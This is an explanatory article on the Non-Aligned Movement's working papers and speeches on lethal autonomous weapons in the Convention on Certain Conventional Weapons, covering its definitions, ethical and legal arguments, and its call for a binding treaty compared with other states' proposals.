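# The Non-Aligned Movement's working papers on lethal autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

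## What are these papers, and on whose behalf do they speak?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that can pick out and attack a target without a person directing them, though governments disagree on the exact definition. They discuss LAWS in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Since 2017, a large group of mostly developing countries has submitted a few working papers and given a larger number of speeches there as the "Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) and Other States Parties to the CCW". The group holds that people must keep control over all weapons, and it wants a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations.

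### The convention and its expert group

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to deal with conventional weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The main treaty contains only general provisions, and separate protocols set the rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on LAWS would most naturally become another protocol. In a 2025 briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch counted five protocols and 128 High Contracting Parties, the CCW's term for states that have joined. The parties include all the major military powers, which makes the forum attractive to a group that wants a treaty. The states that build these weapons would have reviewed any protocol adopted there, though each would still have to join it.

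The parties held informal meetings on LAWS from 2014 to 2016. Their Fifth Review Conference, one of the CCW's periodic stocktaking meetings, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and gave it a long list of topics, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). Eighty-six countries attended the first session, on 13–17 November 2017, according to Teicher (2025) in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the GGE is not limited to specialists. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), every CCW party may take part, and so may other states as observers, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

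The CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. In the first week of the GGE, Acheson (2017) reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that a majority of states saw a legally binding instrument as the best option, but a majority is not enough under this rule. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at the Review Conference of November 2026 backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and after a night of redrafting the conference settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

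A working paper is a written submission by one state or group. The United Nations numbers it (CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.10 is the tenth working paper of the GGE's 2022 series) and circulates it, but no other delegation has to agree with it. A statement is a speech under an agenda item, and it often shares much of its text with a working paper. An agreed report carries more weight because any party could have blocked it and none did. In 2018 the GGE agreed on a set of possible guiding principles, which the Secretary-General praised in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Consensus on Possible Guiding Principles*. It reached agreement again on 4 September 2026, when it adopted a final report with a set of elements for an instrument.

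Even a report agreed by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is not law, because the GGE could only recommend that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide on further work. The GGE's chair from 2024 to 2026, in den Bosch, presented its final report in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. A NAM working paper is good evidence of what the movement wanted, but it does not show that anyone else agreed.

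### The Movement and the "other States Parties"

The Non-Aligned Movement began during the Cold War among countries that did not want to belong to either bloc, and it held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961. The Movement's *Final Document* (2018), from a meeting of foreign ministers in Baku, lists 120 members. The Movement has no permanent secretariat. The country that hosts a summit chairs the Movement until the next one.

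Some members of the Movement have never joined the CCW, which is why the papers refer to "NAM States Parties". The words "and Other States Parties" allow CCW parties outside the Movement to support the same text. The GGE's 2018 report (United Nations, 2018) similarly describes Venezuela as speaking for the Movement "and other High Contracting Parties to the CCW".

The group does not say who these others are in its 2022 paper or its later CCW speeches. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, Venezuela delivered a statement for the Non-Aligned Movement (2018) "and China", and Uganda did the same for the Non-Aligned Movement (2025) as chair of what it called "NAM + China". This is weak evidence that the others in Geneva include China, which spoke for itself in the GGE and submitted its own position paper in 2018.

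The wording also affects how many states can be counted as demanding a treaty. The clearest case is Uganda's speech to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025), the Movement as a whole holds only that LAWS raise ethical, legal and security questions that states should examine thoroughly. The call on the "urgent need to pursue a legally-binding instrument" comes from the "NAM States Parties to the CCW", so it can't be attributed to all 120 members of the Movement.

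The Non-Aligned Movement's *Working paper* (2022) similarly alternates between two names. It mostly uses "the Group of NAM" in the paragraphs on ethics, human control and state responsibility, and "NAM States Parties and Other States Parties" when it calls for a treaty and a new mandate. If this was deliberate, the states outside the movement endorsed the demand for a treaty more firmly than the reasons for it. It may just as well be loose drafting, since the group doesn't explain the difference and changes names several times within two pages.

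Members of the Movement also speak for themselves. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, part of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom's archive of these meetings, lists Venezuela as opening the debate for the Movement on 13 November 2017. Sri Lanka, Cuba, Pakistan, India, South Africa and Morocco, all members, spoke on their own behalf the same day, and Venezuela gave a national statement two days later. The group submits the position its members can hold in common, and several of them go further, or less far, when they speak alone.

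The Movement also acts as a bloc in filling CCW offices. The presidency of large meetings rotates among groups of states. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025), which covers the November 2025 meeting of the parties, says that the Eastern European Group gave up its turn to preside over the 2026 Review Conference, which was to decide on a treaty mandate. The nomination then fell to NAM, which did not find a candidate. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Western group put forward Switzerland's ambassador on 17 June, and the parties approved the choice a week later. NAM's reasons are not public, though the *CCW Report* remarks that hardly anyone seemed to want the job after procedural disputes had held up several CCW meetings.

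### Where the position comes from

The group's position in Geneva builds on documents from the Movement's summits. In the first paragraph of the 2022 paper, the Non-Aligned Movement bases its position on the Final Document of its eighteenth summit, held in Baku in October 2019. Such documents cover all of world politics as the Movement sees it, from Security Council reform to fisheries, with disarmament as one chapter among many. Foreign ministers meet between summits to review the text and prepare the next one.

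In its ministers' document of April 2018, for example, the Non-Aligned Movement reaffirmed all the "principled positions and decisions" of its 2016 summit, of every earlier summit, and of the earlier ministerial conferences. Positions therefore accumulate, and only a meeting of ministers or heads of state can formally change one. The delegation that coordinates the group in Geneva turns the agreed language into a paper for the GGE and adds detail suited to the current agenda. One slightly odd result is that, in the 2022 paper, CCW parties from outside the Movement "re-emphasize" the position of a summit to which they did not belong.

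By November 2024 the source had changed. In Uganda's statement that month, the Non-Aligned Movement (2024) cited a document from a ministerial meeting in Baku on 5–6 July 2023, but still called this the position of the "Heads of State or Government", a phrase kept from when it cited a summit. Other wording was also carried over. One sentence of the August 2022 paper begins with "Conscious of the rapid development" of LAWS, becomes ungrammatical at "is alarming and worrying", and then calls for urgent, precautionary action by the CCW. The speeches of November 2022 and November 2024 repeat it with the same error. When the group repeats a sentence for years, this shows that no member has objected, but it is weak evidence of how strongly any one member feels.

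### Venezuela, then Uganda

Venezuela spoke for the Movement in 2017 and 2018 because it chaired the whole Movement, having hosted the 2016 summit on Margarita Island. It is less clear why Venezuela kept speaking for it in the CCW after Azerbaijan took over as chair in October 2019. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* records two NAM statements delivered by Venezuela on 28 September 2021, and the 2022 working paper also came from Venezuela.

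Venezuela's ambassador, Hector Constant Rosales, gave a speech for the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) in November 2022, under a letterhead that describes Venezuela as "Coordinator of the Group of NAM and Other States Parties to the CCW". This role is separate from chairing the Movement and covers only the one treaty. Most likely Venezuela took it on while it chaired the Movement and kept it afterwards. The Movement divides its work by forum elsewhere too. In a 2025 First Committee debate, for example, Nepal aligned itself with a NAM statement that Indonesia had delivered, according to a United Nations transcript.

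Uganda became chair of the Movement in January 2024, and by November of that year it was also speaking for the group in the CCW. Uganda's Mission in Geneva's *Amb Kafeero Delivers NAM Statement on Meeting of Contracting Parties* (2024) names the speaker as Arthur Kafeero, the deputy permanent representative. The letterhead reads "Chair", where Venezuela's had read "Coordinator". It is less clear exactly when the role changed hands. The heading of the 2024 speech still refers to the "2023 Meeting", and its last page carries the address of Azerbaijan's mission, so Azerbaijan may have worked on a version in 2023.

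On 8 October 2025, Uganda's deputy permanent representative, Kwoba Godfrey, spoke for the Movement on LAWS in New York. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2025) records that Kafeero chaired the annual meeting of the CCW parties a month later. Uganda also opened the preparatory meeting of September 2026, but as outgoing chair of the parties, not on behalf of NAM. It is less certain who delivered the group's statements in 2026.

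### The documents

The two early working papers share a title, "General principles". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* gives the first under the group's name alone, while Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* names Venezuela as the state that submitted the second. The speeches of 2018 appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Together with the later texts, the main items are these:

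| Date | Document | Speaker or submitter | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Working paper CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.10, "General principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" | NAM and Other States Parties | General principles for the GGE's first session |
| 13 November 2017 | Statement to the GGE | Venezuela | Contribution to the opening exchange of views |
| 16 November 2017 | Statement to the GGE | NAM | Views on the way ahead for the GGE |
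| April 2018 session | Working paper CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.1, "General principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems" | Venezuela | General principles for the GGE's second year |
| 9 April 2018 | Statement to the GGE | Venezuela | Contribution to the opening exchange of views |
| 29 and 30 August 2018 | Two statements to the GGE | Venezuela | Views on policy options, shortly before talks on the GGE's report |
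| 28 September 2021 | Two statements to the GGE | Venezuela | Interventions in the second of that year's three sessions |
| 9 August 2022 | Working paper CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.10 | Venezuela | Request for a GGE mandate focused on a binding instrument |
| 16–18 November 2022 | Statement to the annual meeting of the parties | Venezuela (Constant Rosales) | The same request, put to the body that sets the mandate |
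| 13–15 November 2024 | Statement to the annual meeting of the parties | Uganda (Kafeero) | Treaty demand restated under the GGE's 2023 mandate |
| 8 October 2025 | Statement to the First Committee, New York | Uganda (Godfrey) | Call for early progress on the GGE chair's draft, the "rolling text" |

The Non-Aligned Movement probably wrote its 2022 paper before or during that year's GGE sessions, although the United Nations issued it on 9 August, after they had ended. The sessions ran on 7–11 March and 25–29 July, and in the paper's last paragraph the Movement looks forward to taking part in the GGE's meetings "this year". Three months after the paper was issued, Venezuela read much of it out to the parties. Nine of the thirty paragraphs in that speech were about LAWS, and the speech also included complaints about the arms trade, military spending and the CCW's finances.

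## Why do the papers say that machines must not decide to kill?

The group objects to LAWS on ethical grounds because it believes nobody should hand a machine the power to decide who lives and who dies. It also objects on the basis of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and human rights law. The 2022 working paper contains these ethical and legal objections, defines LAWS, and includes a rule that people must control every weapon.

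### The definition and the rule

In paragraph 8 of that paper, the Non-Aligned Movement describes LAWS as weapons that can select and engage (attack) a target "without the direct control or supervision of a human". CCW delegates call selecting and engaging targets the critical functions. The definition therefore covers a drone that searches an area, picks out a vehicle and fires while nobody is watching, but not one that flies itself to the area and waits for a pilot to pick the target.

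Some other states refer to intervention rather than supervision. Article 36 (2023), a British organisation that works on weapons policy, quotes a joint paper from the United States about weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The provisional wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) also refers to intervention. The difference matters when an operator watches a weapon and does nothing. The weapon could count as LAWS under the American wording because nobody has intervened, but it may not under the Movement's, since the operator has supervised it. France used supervision as its test in 2017, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, and held that only future technology was at issue. Egypt, a member of the Movement, said that existing systems could count too.

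The group says in paragraphs 9 and 12 that all weapons must remain "under the direct control and supervision of humans at all times". This rule covers far more than LAWS. Read literally, it would outlaw missiles that home in on a target after launch. It would also outlaw every landmine, since nobody controls a mine once soldiers have laid it, although the CCW's own protocol on mines allows some of them. The group can hardly have meant to ban all these weapons.

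Three months later, Constant Rosales (2022), in *Statement on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement*, asked for regulations to ensure "meaningful human control" but left out both the definition and the rule. This suggests that the strict rule was not the group's priority, but it doesn't prove that the group had changed its mind, because a speech to the parties has to cover many subjects.

The Non-Aligned Movement asked for less precaution in 2022 than in 2017. In November 2017, it wanted all parties to commit not to develop or use autonomous weapons until they had a treaty, according to Acheson's *In pursuit of the unizonk* (2017). The 2022 paper calls for urgent, precautionary action but does not include such a moratorium. The group had already demanded both prohibitions and regulations in its 2018 paper, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quotes.

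### The ethical argument

The group makes its ethical argument in half a sentence of paragraph 12, saying that it is unethical to delegate "the power to make life and death decisions" to machines. The group gives no reason, but others in the same debate did. Marie-Helen Parizeau presented the findings of a UNESCO ethics commission to the GGE in November 2017. The commission held that people cannot delegate moral responsibility for taking a life to a machine, because this would violate human dignity and devalue all human life, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reports. In a 2018 document that the Arms Control Association excerpted, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raised similar concerns, which it thought might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people and limit even those aimed at objects. Governments also cited the Martens Clause, according to Human Rights Watch. This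 provision of IHL protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty covers the case, so it gives the ethical argument some legal basis.

Opponents reply that autonomous weapons could save lives. In April 2018, Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian robotics researcher, asked the GGE whether it was better to let a human operator make a wrong decision and let people die, or to use a smart weapon that causes far fewer casualties (GGE on LAWS, *Chair's summary of the discussion*, 2018). If the group's objection is about dignity, a lower death toll doesn't answer it, but the group then has to accept that its rule might sometimes forbid the weapon that would kill fewer civilians. The group's 2022 paper doesn't address that choice and moves straight from ethics to IHL as if the two could not conflict.

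Some delegates doubted that machines decide anything. They asked whether a machine has any agency or just responds to set inputs. If it only responds, the person who switched it on made the decision and did not delegate it to the machine.

The group can explain why machines must not decide to kill without claiming that machines have minds. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to hit any vehicle that fits a certain profile. The commander has approved a type of target, but nobody has considered whether to attack a particular vehicle and kill the people in it. This is a serious objection, but it applies equally to landmines and to shells fired at a map square, so the group would still have to explain why autonomy makes the problem worse.

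### Can a machine exercise the judgment that the law requires?

In paragraph 15(b), the group argues that lethal autonomous weapons cannot exercise human judgment in line with three "cardinal rules" of international humanitarian law. Distinction requires fighters to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing means that endanger fewer people, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

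The most detailed reply came in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the April session. American officials listed five ways in which autonomy could reduce harm to civilians:

- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves
- software that finds civilians in hours of surveillance video
- better estimates of what a strike will do
- automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets
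- machines that reduce the need to shoot back at once in self-defence

The officials recalled the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. A more accurate weapon needs a smaller warhead and fewer shots. They concluded that states should encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it.

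Much of this is compatible with the group's position. Video analysis and damage estimates inform a person, who then decides. The bombs at Thanh Hoa followed a laser that aircrew had pointed at the bridge. In the American description, even a missile that locks on after launch looks for the target "that the human operator intends to hit". These examples are good evidence that guidance makes attacks more accurate, but not that civilians are safer when the machine picks the target.

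The CBU-105 comes closer, because this bomb releases submunitions that use sensors to find tanks and armoured vehicles. But the officials gave no casualty figures for it or for any other weapon on their list. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reports that Egypt and Sierra Leone had already questioned an expert's claim at the 2017 session that autonomous weapons would cause less collateral damage.

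The American case is stronger when it concerns the future. The Center for a New American Security asked "What if technology improves?" in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), and saw little sense in banning weapons because of the limits of current machines. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and a professor at Duke University, told the GGE on LAWS in 2018 that these weapons would discriminate far better than people once engineers had solved problems with computer perception. If the Non-Aligned Movement means that machines make too many mistakes, its argument weakens as machines improve.

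The group could instead mean that only people can exercise human judgment, however good machines become. It would then have to show why the law should require human judgment when a machine gets better results. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommended that the CCW focus on reducing inadvertent attacks rather than on human control, which CNA regarded as a matter of process.

The group's strongest argument is about proportionality. Engineers can count how often a machine mistakes a bus for a tank, but they have no agreed way to score whether ten civilian deaths were excessive for destroying one radar station. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could prove that a machine had learned to judge this well.

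### Who has the legal duties?

In paragraph 15(c), the group says that the legal duties fall on those who "plan, decide upon, and carry out an attack", and that nobody can transfer these duties to a machine, a computer program or a weapon system. Few in the GGE dispute this, and the GGE agreed in 2018 that accountability cannot pass to machines (quoted in Scoop, *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN*).

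But opponents can use this principle to answer the argument about judgment. If the duties belong to people, the commander has to judge before launch that using this weapon in this place will be lawful, and the weapon doesn't have to weigh anything. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) uses the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which would allow all the judgment to come before launch. A set of principles and good practices that the United Nations (2022) circulated as a working paper expressly covers cases where the operator has not identified a specific target before activating the weapon.

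The best reply is in paragraph 11, where the group raises concerns about predictability and about how LAWS interact with "the dynamic environment of warfare". A commander's judgment before launch depends on how well the commander can predict what will happen afterwards. If a school bus drives into the area an hour later, the duty to call off the attack has little effect unless someone can see the bus and stop the weapon. This is a good reason to limit how long a weapon may search and how large an area it may cover, but a weaker reason to demand direct control at every moment, because a commander can often foresee what a weapon will do in the next thirty seconds over empty sea.

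The group also wants states to answer for unlawful acts that LAWS cause. The GGE had already concluded at its first session that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. Lieutenant Colonel Alan Brown of the British Ministry of Defence told the same session that there was no accountability gap, because the commander would be responsible. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3* records his view that only a change in the law could create such a gap.

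Brown is largely right about states, which answer for what their armed forces do with any weapon. But someone must first have broken the law. Suppose a well-tested weapon hits a clinic for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and the commander acted reasonably. There may be no crime, because war crimes generally require some kind of guilty mind, and there may be no breach of IHL for the state to answer for. The Belgian philosopher Dominique Lambert told the GGE in 2018 that nobody can hold a machine accountable or penalise it, and in a case like this there may be nobody else to blame. In its 2022 paper, the group asks states to discuss and ensure responsibility, but it proposes no rule, such as liability without fault, that would cover such cases.

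### Weapons that cannot pick out one target

IHL prohibits attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective, and weapons that cannot be aimed at one. In paragraph 15(a), the group says that LAWS not designed to be capable of engaging "a specific single target object" carry an inherent risk of indiscriminate effects.

This wording resembles a passage in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States cited for the opposite purpose. It argued that submunitions that each detect and engage a single target can avoid indiscriminate effects, and gave the CBU-105 as an example. The group's argument therefore applies to crude weapons but not sophisticated ones. A weapon that reliably picks out one tank meets this standard whether or not a person is watching, so the group would need one of its other arguments to object to it.

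### Is existing law enough?

Some delegations told the GGE on LAWS in 2018 that existing law, particularly IHL, is sufficient. Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes an earlier paper, subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can", that made much the same argument against a ban. On this view, a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already unlawful to use, and states should identify such weapons in the legal reviews of new weapons that, as SIPRI notes, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. The United States took this approach in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), which covers how to apply existing requirements to autonomous functions.

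*Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, gives the usual reply that IHL does not adequately address these weapons and that new law would clarify and strengthen it. Legal reviews also have limits. Delegates in 2018 wondered whether a state could properly review a system that engineers could not certify, and whether a weapon that keeps learning would need a new review before each use.

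Delegates pointed out in the same session that terms such as "human control" create no obligation under IHL, although states might derive one from the need to comply with it. The rule in paragraph 9 is therefore a proposal for new law. Someone who cares only about how well a weapon follows IHL can reasonably say that existing law is enough, but the ethical argument requires more, because a weapon might follow every rule of IHL with nobody in control of it.

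The group also insists on human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war and generally allows police to kill only when necessary to protect life. Moyes (2019), writing for Article 36, criticised the GGE's guiding principles for leaving it out. Moyes argued that when states affirm only that IHL applies, they seem to promote something comprehensive but are narrowing the discussion. The criticism matters most for armed police drones or automatic border guns, but a CCW protocol would be a poor way to regulate either because the CCW covers armed conflict.

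Even in war, human rights law could add a ban on discrimination. *Because We Take Our Values to War*, a law journal article on the views that states sent to the UN in 2024, similarly argues that autonomous weapons should have to be free of algorithmic bias as well as follow IHL. A system that mistakes men of one ethnic group for fighters more often than other men would not meet that requirement.

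### A missile defence in automatic mode

For example, a battery might protect a base against missiles. Its radar detects an incoming object, and its computer calculates whether the object threatens the base. If so, the battery fires by itself when in automatic mode. An operator watches the screen and has perhaps ten seconds to abort, but cannot choose a target or fire.

Armies already use similar systems. The United States cited C-RAM, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and argued that it gives forces more time to consider their response to an attack. Delegates studied a system of this kind in April 2018.

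In paragraph 8, LAWS are weapons that work without direct control "or" supervision. In ordinary English that means with neither, and this battery has a supervisor, so it isn't LAWS. In paragraph 9, every weapon needs direct control "and" supervision. The operator does not directly control the battery, so it breaks the rule. The full set of cases looks like this:

| Direct control? | Supervision? | LAWS under paragraph 8? | Acceptable under paragraph 9? |
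|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes (the missile defence) | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Other readings of the text avoid this result, but each creates a problem. If the power to abort counts as direct control, the battery is acceptable, but so is a weapon that hunts people while its operator has ten seconds to object. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* reports that the roboticist Noel Sharkey has warned of "automation bias", people's tendency to assume that a computer's suggestion is right, and ten seconds gives an operator little time to overcome it. If "without direct control or supervision" means lacking either one, the two paragraphs agree, but the battery counts as LAWS, and so do defences that many armies rely on. Saudi Arabia, a member of the Movement, has Patriot batteries that can work in this way.

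The group probably did not want to ban missile defences. Its arguments are weaker for these systems, since the target is a missile and the main danger to people is that the computer mistakes an aircraft for one. Constant Rosales also told the parties that an important principle of the CCW is to balance humanitarian concerns with "legitimate military utility". The battery might be one of the "semi-autonomous weapons" that the group mentions in paragraphs 7 and 18 but does not define.

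Delegates had seen the difficulty in 2018, when they discussed whether the GGE's mandate covered close-in defences and whether a "stop button" should affect how they characterised a weapon, a question they left for later. The Non-Aligned Movement's 2022 paper still had no clear answer. The Movement nearly admitted this in paragraph 10, where it wrote that "meaningful" and "effective" human control do not settle every question, and that states need a common understanding of what these terms entail in practice.

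Yet in paragraph 18(d) the group asks for regulations to ensure "meaningful human control", the standard it has just called unsettled. Direct control at all times is also much stricter than most people's idea of meaningful control. A pilot who identifies an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it has surely exercised meaningful control, even though direct control ended at launch. The group would have to say which standard it wants before anyone could write a rule for missile defences.

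## What treaty do the papers ask for, and why do they reject weaker measures?

The Non-Aligned Movement wants a treaty but says little about what it should contain. Paragraph 17 of its 2022 paper sees "an urgent need to pursue a legally binding instrument under the Convention", with both prohibitions and regulations. Paragraph 18 asks the parties to strengthen the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and focus it on such an instrument. The mandate at the time told the GGE to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", a term broad enough to include measures weaker than a treaty.

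A treaty negotiated "under the Convention" would give every CCW party a veto over it. States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions avoided this problem by negotiating elsewhere. China gave the usual argument for staying in the CCW when it told the GGE in 2017 that a treaty made without the "major players" would be "meaningless", according to Acheson. France (2024) similarly called the CCW the only forum where measures could win acceptance from the states likely to develop LAWS.

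The group never uses the word "negotiate" in the 2022 paper. It wants states to "pursue" a treaty and the GGE to "focus on" one, though it gives "concluding" a treaty as the objective.

### The seven elements

The group wants the new mandate to take these elements into account:

- how states implement and enforce international law, including through new binding provisions
- the responsibility of states for unlawful acts that LAWS cause
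- human responsibility and accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapon
- ethical concerns, leading to regulations that ensure meaningful human control
- common understandings and definitions, including of semi-autonomous weapons
- military technology, the risk of an arms race and the technology gap between states
- effects on international and regional peace and security

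Most of these are subjects to discuss. Meaningful human control is the only specific result the group wants from the rules, and the call for new binding provisions repeats the main demand.

The group doesn't explain what it means by the technology gap, but Ambassador Constant Rosales's speech for the Non-Aligned Movement three months later gives some idea. The ambassador complained that the leading makers of advanced weapons try to restrict simpler ones, such as small arms, which other states buy for self-defence. The group called this a double standard and wanted states to deal with the most sophisticated and destructive weapons first. Uganda had raised a related worry in 2017, when it asked where states were most likely to test autonomous weapons.

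A ban would narrow the gap by holding back the states that are ahead, while regulation might widen it, because rich armies could most easily meet strict standards for testing and control. The group doesn't discuss this difference. In the same speech, it affirmed every state's right to acquire conventional arms for its defence, so it was not asking its own members to forgo advanced weapons altogether.

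### Which weapons would the treaty ban?

A treaty with prohibitions and regulations has to separate the weapons that states must give up from those they may keep under conditions. The group never says which weapons belong in each category, but Acheson reports that in November 2017 Cuba wanted the treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones.

This fits much of the 2022 paper, in which the group defines LAWS by the lack of human control or supervision and wants states to agree on what semi-autonomous weapons are. But in paragraph 14 the group supports "the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons" to minimise their occurrence, effects and risks. That would be an odd aim for a treaty that bans them all, and the wording could leave some LAWS lawful. Cuba's answer is one member's reading, which the group did not adopt in the 2022 paper or the November speech.

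It is also unclear what states would have to stop doing. Algeria, Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan wanted to prohibit the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. China told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2018 that it supported a ban on use, but not on development or production, which would still let states build and stockpile the weapons. The group's phrase "prohibitions and regulations" could cover either version, which probably made it easier for so many states to agree on it.

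### The missing moratorium

In November 2017 the group requested a moratorium that would start before the treaty did. Chile, Nicaragua, Panama and Peru, all members of the Movement, individually supported the same idea, and Chile wanted the GGE to recommend it in its report.

Such a commitment would presumably have been political, with no more legal force than the voluntary measures the group was rejecting that same week. But states making it would have agreed to stop development during negotiations, whereas they could sign a declaration of principles and continue developing the weapons.

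The group had dropped its request for a moratorium by August 2022, and Constant Rosales did not revive it that November. The group did not explain the change on either occasion. Without a moratorium, states can keep developing these weapons during the talks, so those that want the weapons have less reason to finish the talks quickly.

### Why a declaration would not be enough

France and Germany offered the main alternative in 2017. They thought a prohibition was premature and preferred a political declaration, possibly followed by a code of conduct, and a body of technical experts within the CCW. They also favoured national legal reviews of new weapons. According to *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018), the declaration would set out principles such as human control over the use of force and human accountability. Latvia and Poland wanted the experts to report to the GGE and help it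 keep up with the technology.

In paragraph 19 of the 2022 paper, the group says that none of these weaker measures can be "a substitute" for a binding treaty. Its list also includes confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information that make states less suspicious of one another. The list follows the Franco-German package of 2017 so closely that the group probably first drew it up in reply.

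The group gives no reasons for rejecting weaker measures, but other participants gave some. Panama said that a declaration or code of conduct was insufficient and might leave gaps. Cuba and Brazil disliked the idea of an expert group with limited membership. Brazil also supported more standardised weapons reviews, but argued that they would not remove the need for a multilateral treaty. The Nobel Women's Initiative warned that a code of conduct could legitimise research towards fully autonomous weapons.

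In *New law needed now*, Acheson (2018) made the more practical argument that if states don't agree enough for a treaty, they don't agree enough for a declaration either, because any party can block both. This argument was strong at the time, since France and Germany were asking for less than a treaty and could not get it. The United States and Russia opposed both a treaty and a declaration, and China had rejected both a declaration and a code of conduct in 2017.

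This argument is weaker outside the CCW, where willing states can sign a declaration without waiting for the rest. Acheson cites the Safe Schools Declaration, in which about 80 governments had promised to protect students and schools in wartime. The American position also shifted. By March 2022 the United States would accept a voluntary text but not a treaty, and it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing non-binding principles and good practices, which each state would implement as it saw fit.

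The word "substitute" also allows for voluntary measures on the way to a treaty, and members of the Movement took different positions on them. Algeria could not envisage a declaration before a treaty, though other mechanisms might follow the treaty. Chile would accept a declaration as an interim step, preferably one that included a moratorium. In August 2018 Acheson counted Sri Lanka among the apparent supporters of a declaration, although it had called for a binding treaty the year before.

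### What the other proposals contain

By August 2018 there were two concrete proposals, according to *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. One was the Franco-German declaration, and the other was a paper from Austria, Brazil and Chile, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as a "Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-binding Instrument". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) told the General Assembly that the three states wanted the treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. Such a rule would in effect ban any weapon that selects and attacks targets without that control.

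More detailed texts followed. Anand and Puscas (2023) compare them in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute. Set beside the group's 2022 paper, the main proposals add the following:

| Proposal | Binding? | What it contains that the group's paper lacks |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany, 2017 | No | Principles that states could adopt at once, and a standing body of experts |
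| Austria, Brazil and Chile, August 2018 | Yes | An explicit mandate to negotiate, with control over critical functions as the aim |
| Chile and Mexico, August 2021 | Yes | Draft text for the prohibitions and regulations |
| France and Germany, September 2021 | No | A framework of principles, with measures for carrying them out nationally |
| Ten states' "Roadmap", March 2022 | Yes | A recommendation that the next GGE open negotiations on a protocol, and an outline of common ground |
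| Six states' principles, March 2022 | No | Good practices for designing, developing, deploying and using the weapons |
| Eight states' "Protocol VI", July 2022 | Yes | A complete draft protocol in seven articles |

Protocol VI best shows how much the group had left out. Its articles cover general provisions, characterisation (what counts as an autonomous weapon), prohibitions and regulations, weapons reviews, risk mitigation, compliance, and consultations among the parties. Each party would have to deal with violations by people, or on territory, under its jurisdiction or control. Each year the parties would meet and submit reports on their own compliance, which the CCW's support staff would circulate before the meeting.

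The proposed treaty would therefore include weapons reviews, although the group rejects them as a substitute for a treaty. This is consistent with paragraph 19, because a review that a treaty requires is no longer voluntary. Self-reporting is still a weak check on autonomous weapons, because much of what makes them autonomous is software, which outsiders can't count as they would count missiles. But the 2022 paper contains no proposal for checking compliance.

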